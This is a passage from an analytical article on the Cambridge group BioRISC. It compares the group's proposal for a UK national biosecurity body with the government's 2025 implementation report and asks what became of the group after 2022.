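Hobson and colleagues mainly asked for a national body to coordinate biological security. The joint committee had already recommended a "dedicated national centre for biosecurity" in December 2020, and the government had declined to set one up. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, also asked for one in 2021. Hobson and colleagues wanted a more outward-looking body. The committee had emphasised laboratory safety, disease surveillance and the national risk assessment, but they thought it just as urgent to educate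 scientists about security and to keep assessing new biological technologies.

The proposed body would start by developing ways to assess the security risks of research projects from beginning to end, bringing universities and civil society into policymaking, and expanding biosecurity education. Under the proposal, political parties would take part as well as government departments.

Hobson and colleagues agree with a draft World Health Organization framework that practising scientists often do not realise others could misuse their work. But they acknowledge a gap in the argument for education, because this view rests on many small projects rather than a large systematic survey. A national body could have begun by commissioning such a survey.

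BioRISC's influence is clearest in the section on methods. Hobson and colleagues report that the researchers had run 26 horizon scans, and recommend making regular scans a core activity of the new body. They also recommend solution scans and a collection of all the available evidence on biosecurity, including laboratory safety. These suggestions are sensible, but the people making them were also best placed to do the work.

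In July 2025 ministers reported on the strategy that the government adopted in 2023. The table compares the five parts that Hobson and colleagues proposed with their nearest equivalents in the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025).

| Part of the proposed body | Nearest equivalent by July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Steering committee to set priorities and create working groups | Implementation group of directors general, who are senior civil servants |
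| Administration and reporting body | Cabinet Office taskforce of officials and outside experts |
| Strategy working group of experts and senior stakeholders | Partly the same taskforce, with a group of departmental chief scientific advisers |
| Working groups on emerging technologies | Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, with members from industry, universities and think tanks |
| Office for education and outreach to industry and researchers | No single equivalent; the panel consults industry, and public campaigns cover some risks |

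The government had therefore created most of the functions, but spread them across Whitehall. It had also appointed a lead minister for biosecurity. The advisory panel comes closest to what Hobson and colleagues wanted. It had met six times by July 2025, and horizon scanning was among its priorities. On the panel's recommendation, the science department published voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, for the companies that make it and their customers.

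The UK Government also planned to spend more than £1 billion on a network of National Biosecurity Centres. The name recalls the centre the joint committee had asked for, but the network's two sites are scientific facilities: the animal health laboratory at Weybridge and a new centre for the UK Health Security Agency, which was then still at the design stage.

The resemblance between these changes and BioRISC's proposals does not show that BioRISC caused them. The joint committee and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had made the central recommendation before BioRISC did, and the pandemic had given ministers a powerful reason to reorganise. The July 2025 report mentions neither BioRISC nor CSER. That does not rule out their influence, since progress reports seldom acknowledge consultation respondents, and ministers withheld some of the work for security reasons.

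The same problem arises with invasive species. The college had predicted that Aldridge's 2019 scan would help with rapid response plans. By July 2025 the government had published general plans of this kind for invasive freshwater animals and plants, among others. His work may have contributed to them, but ministers do not explain where the plans came from.

### BioRISC after 2022

In March 2022, according to Hobson and colleagues, BioRISC was also finishing an open-access book on better decision making. Sutherland was leading the work, and the book would explain methods such as expert elicitation in detail. That November, the University of Cambridge added BioRISC to an online map of the university's work and described the group as active.

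The public record is thin after that. According to St Catharine's College, Sutherland and Welland both left its Governing Body on 30 September 2023. Welland, who had sat on the advisory board for the Covid-19 scan, also ended his term as Master that day. The trustees give no reason for Sutherland's departure, and they still listed his awards that year among the fellows' achievements. Aldridge was still a trustee in the college's 2024–25 report.

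It is unclear who runs BioRISC now. No public statement since March 2022 appears to confirm that Sutherland is still director or to name a successor. There is also no clear public record of new BioRISC papers, posts or events between 2024 and 2026.

None of this shows that BioRISC has closed. Its members did not use its name consistently even when it was busiest. Silviu Petrovan listed BioRISC as the first affiliation on the scan of animal diseases. On the Covid-19 scan, which BioRISC led, Petrovan and another member, Rebecca Smith, listed only the Department of Zoology. If they and their colleagues have continued the work under the department's name, a search for BioRISC would miss it.
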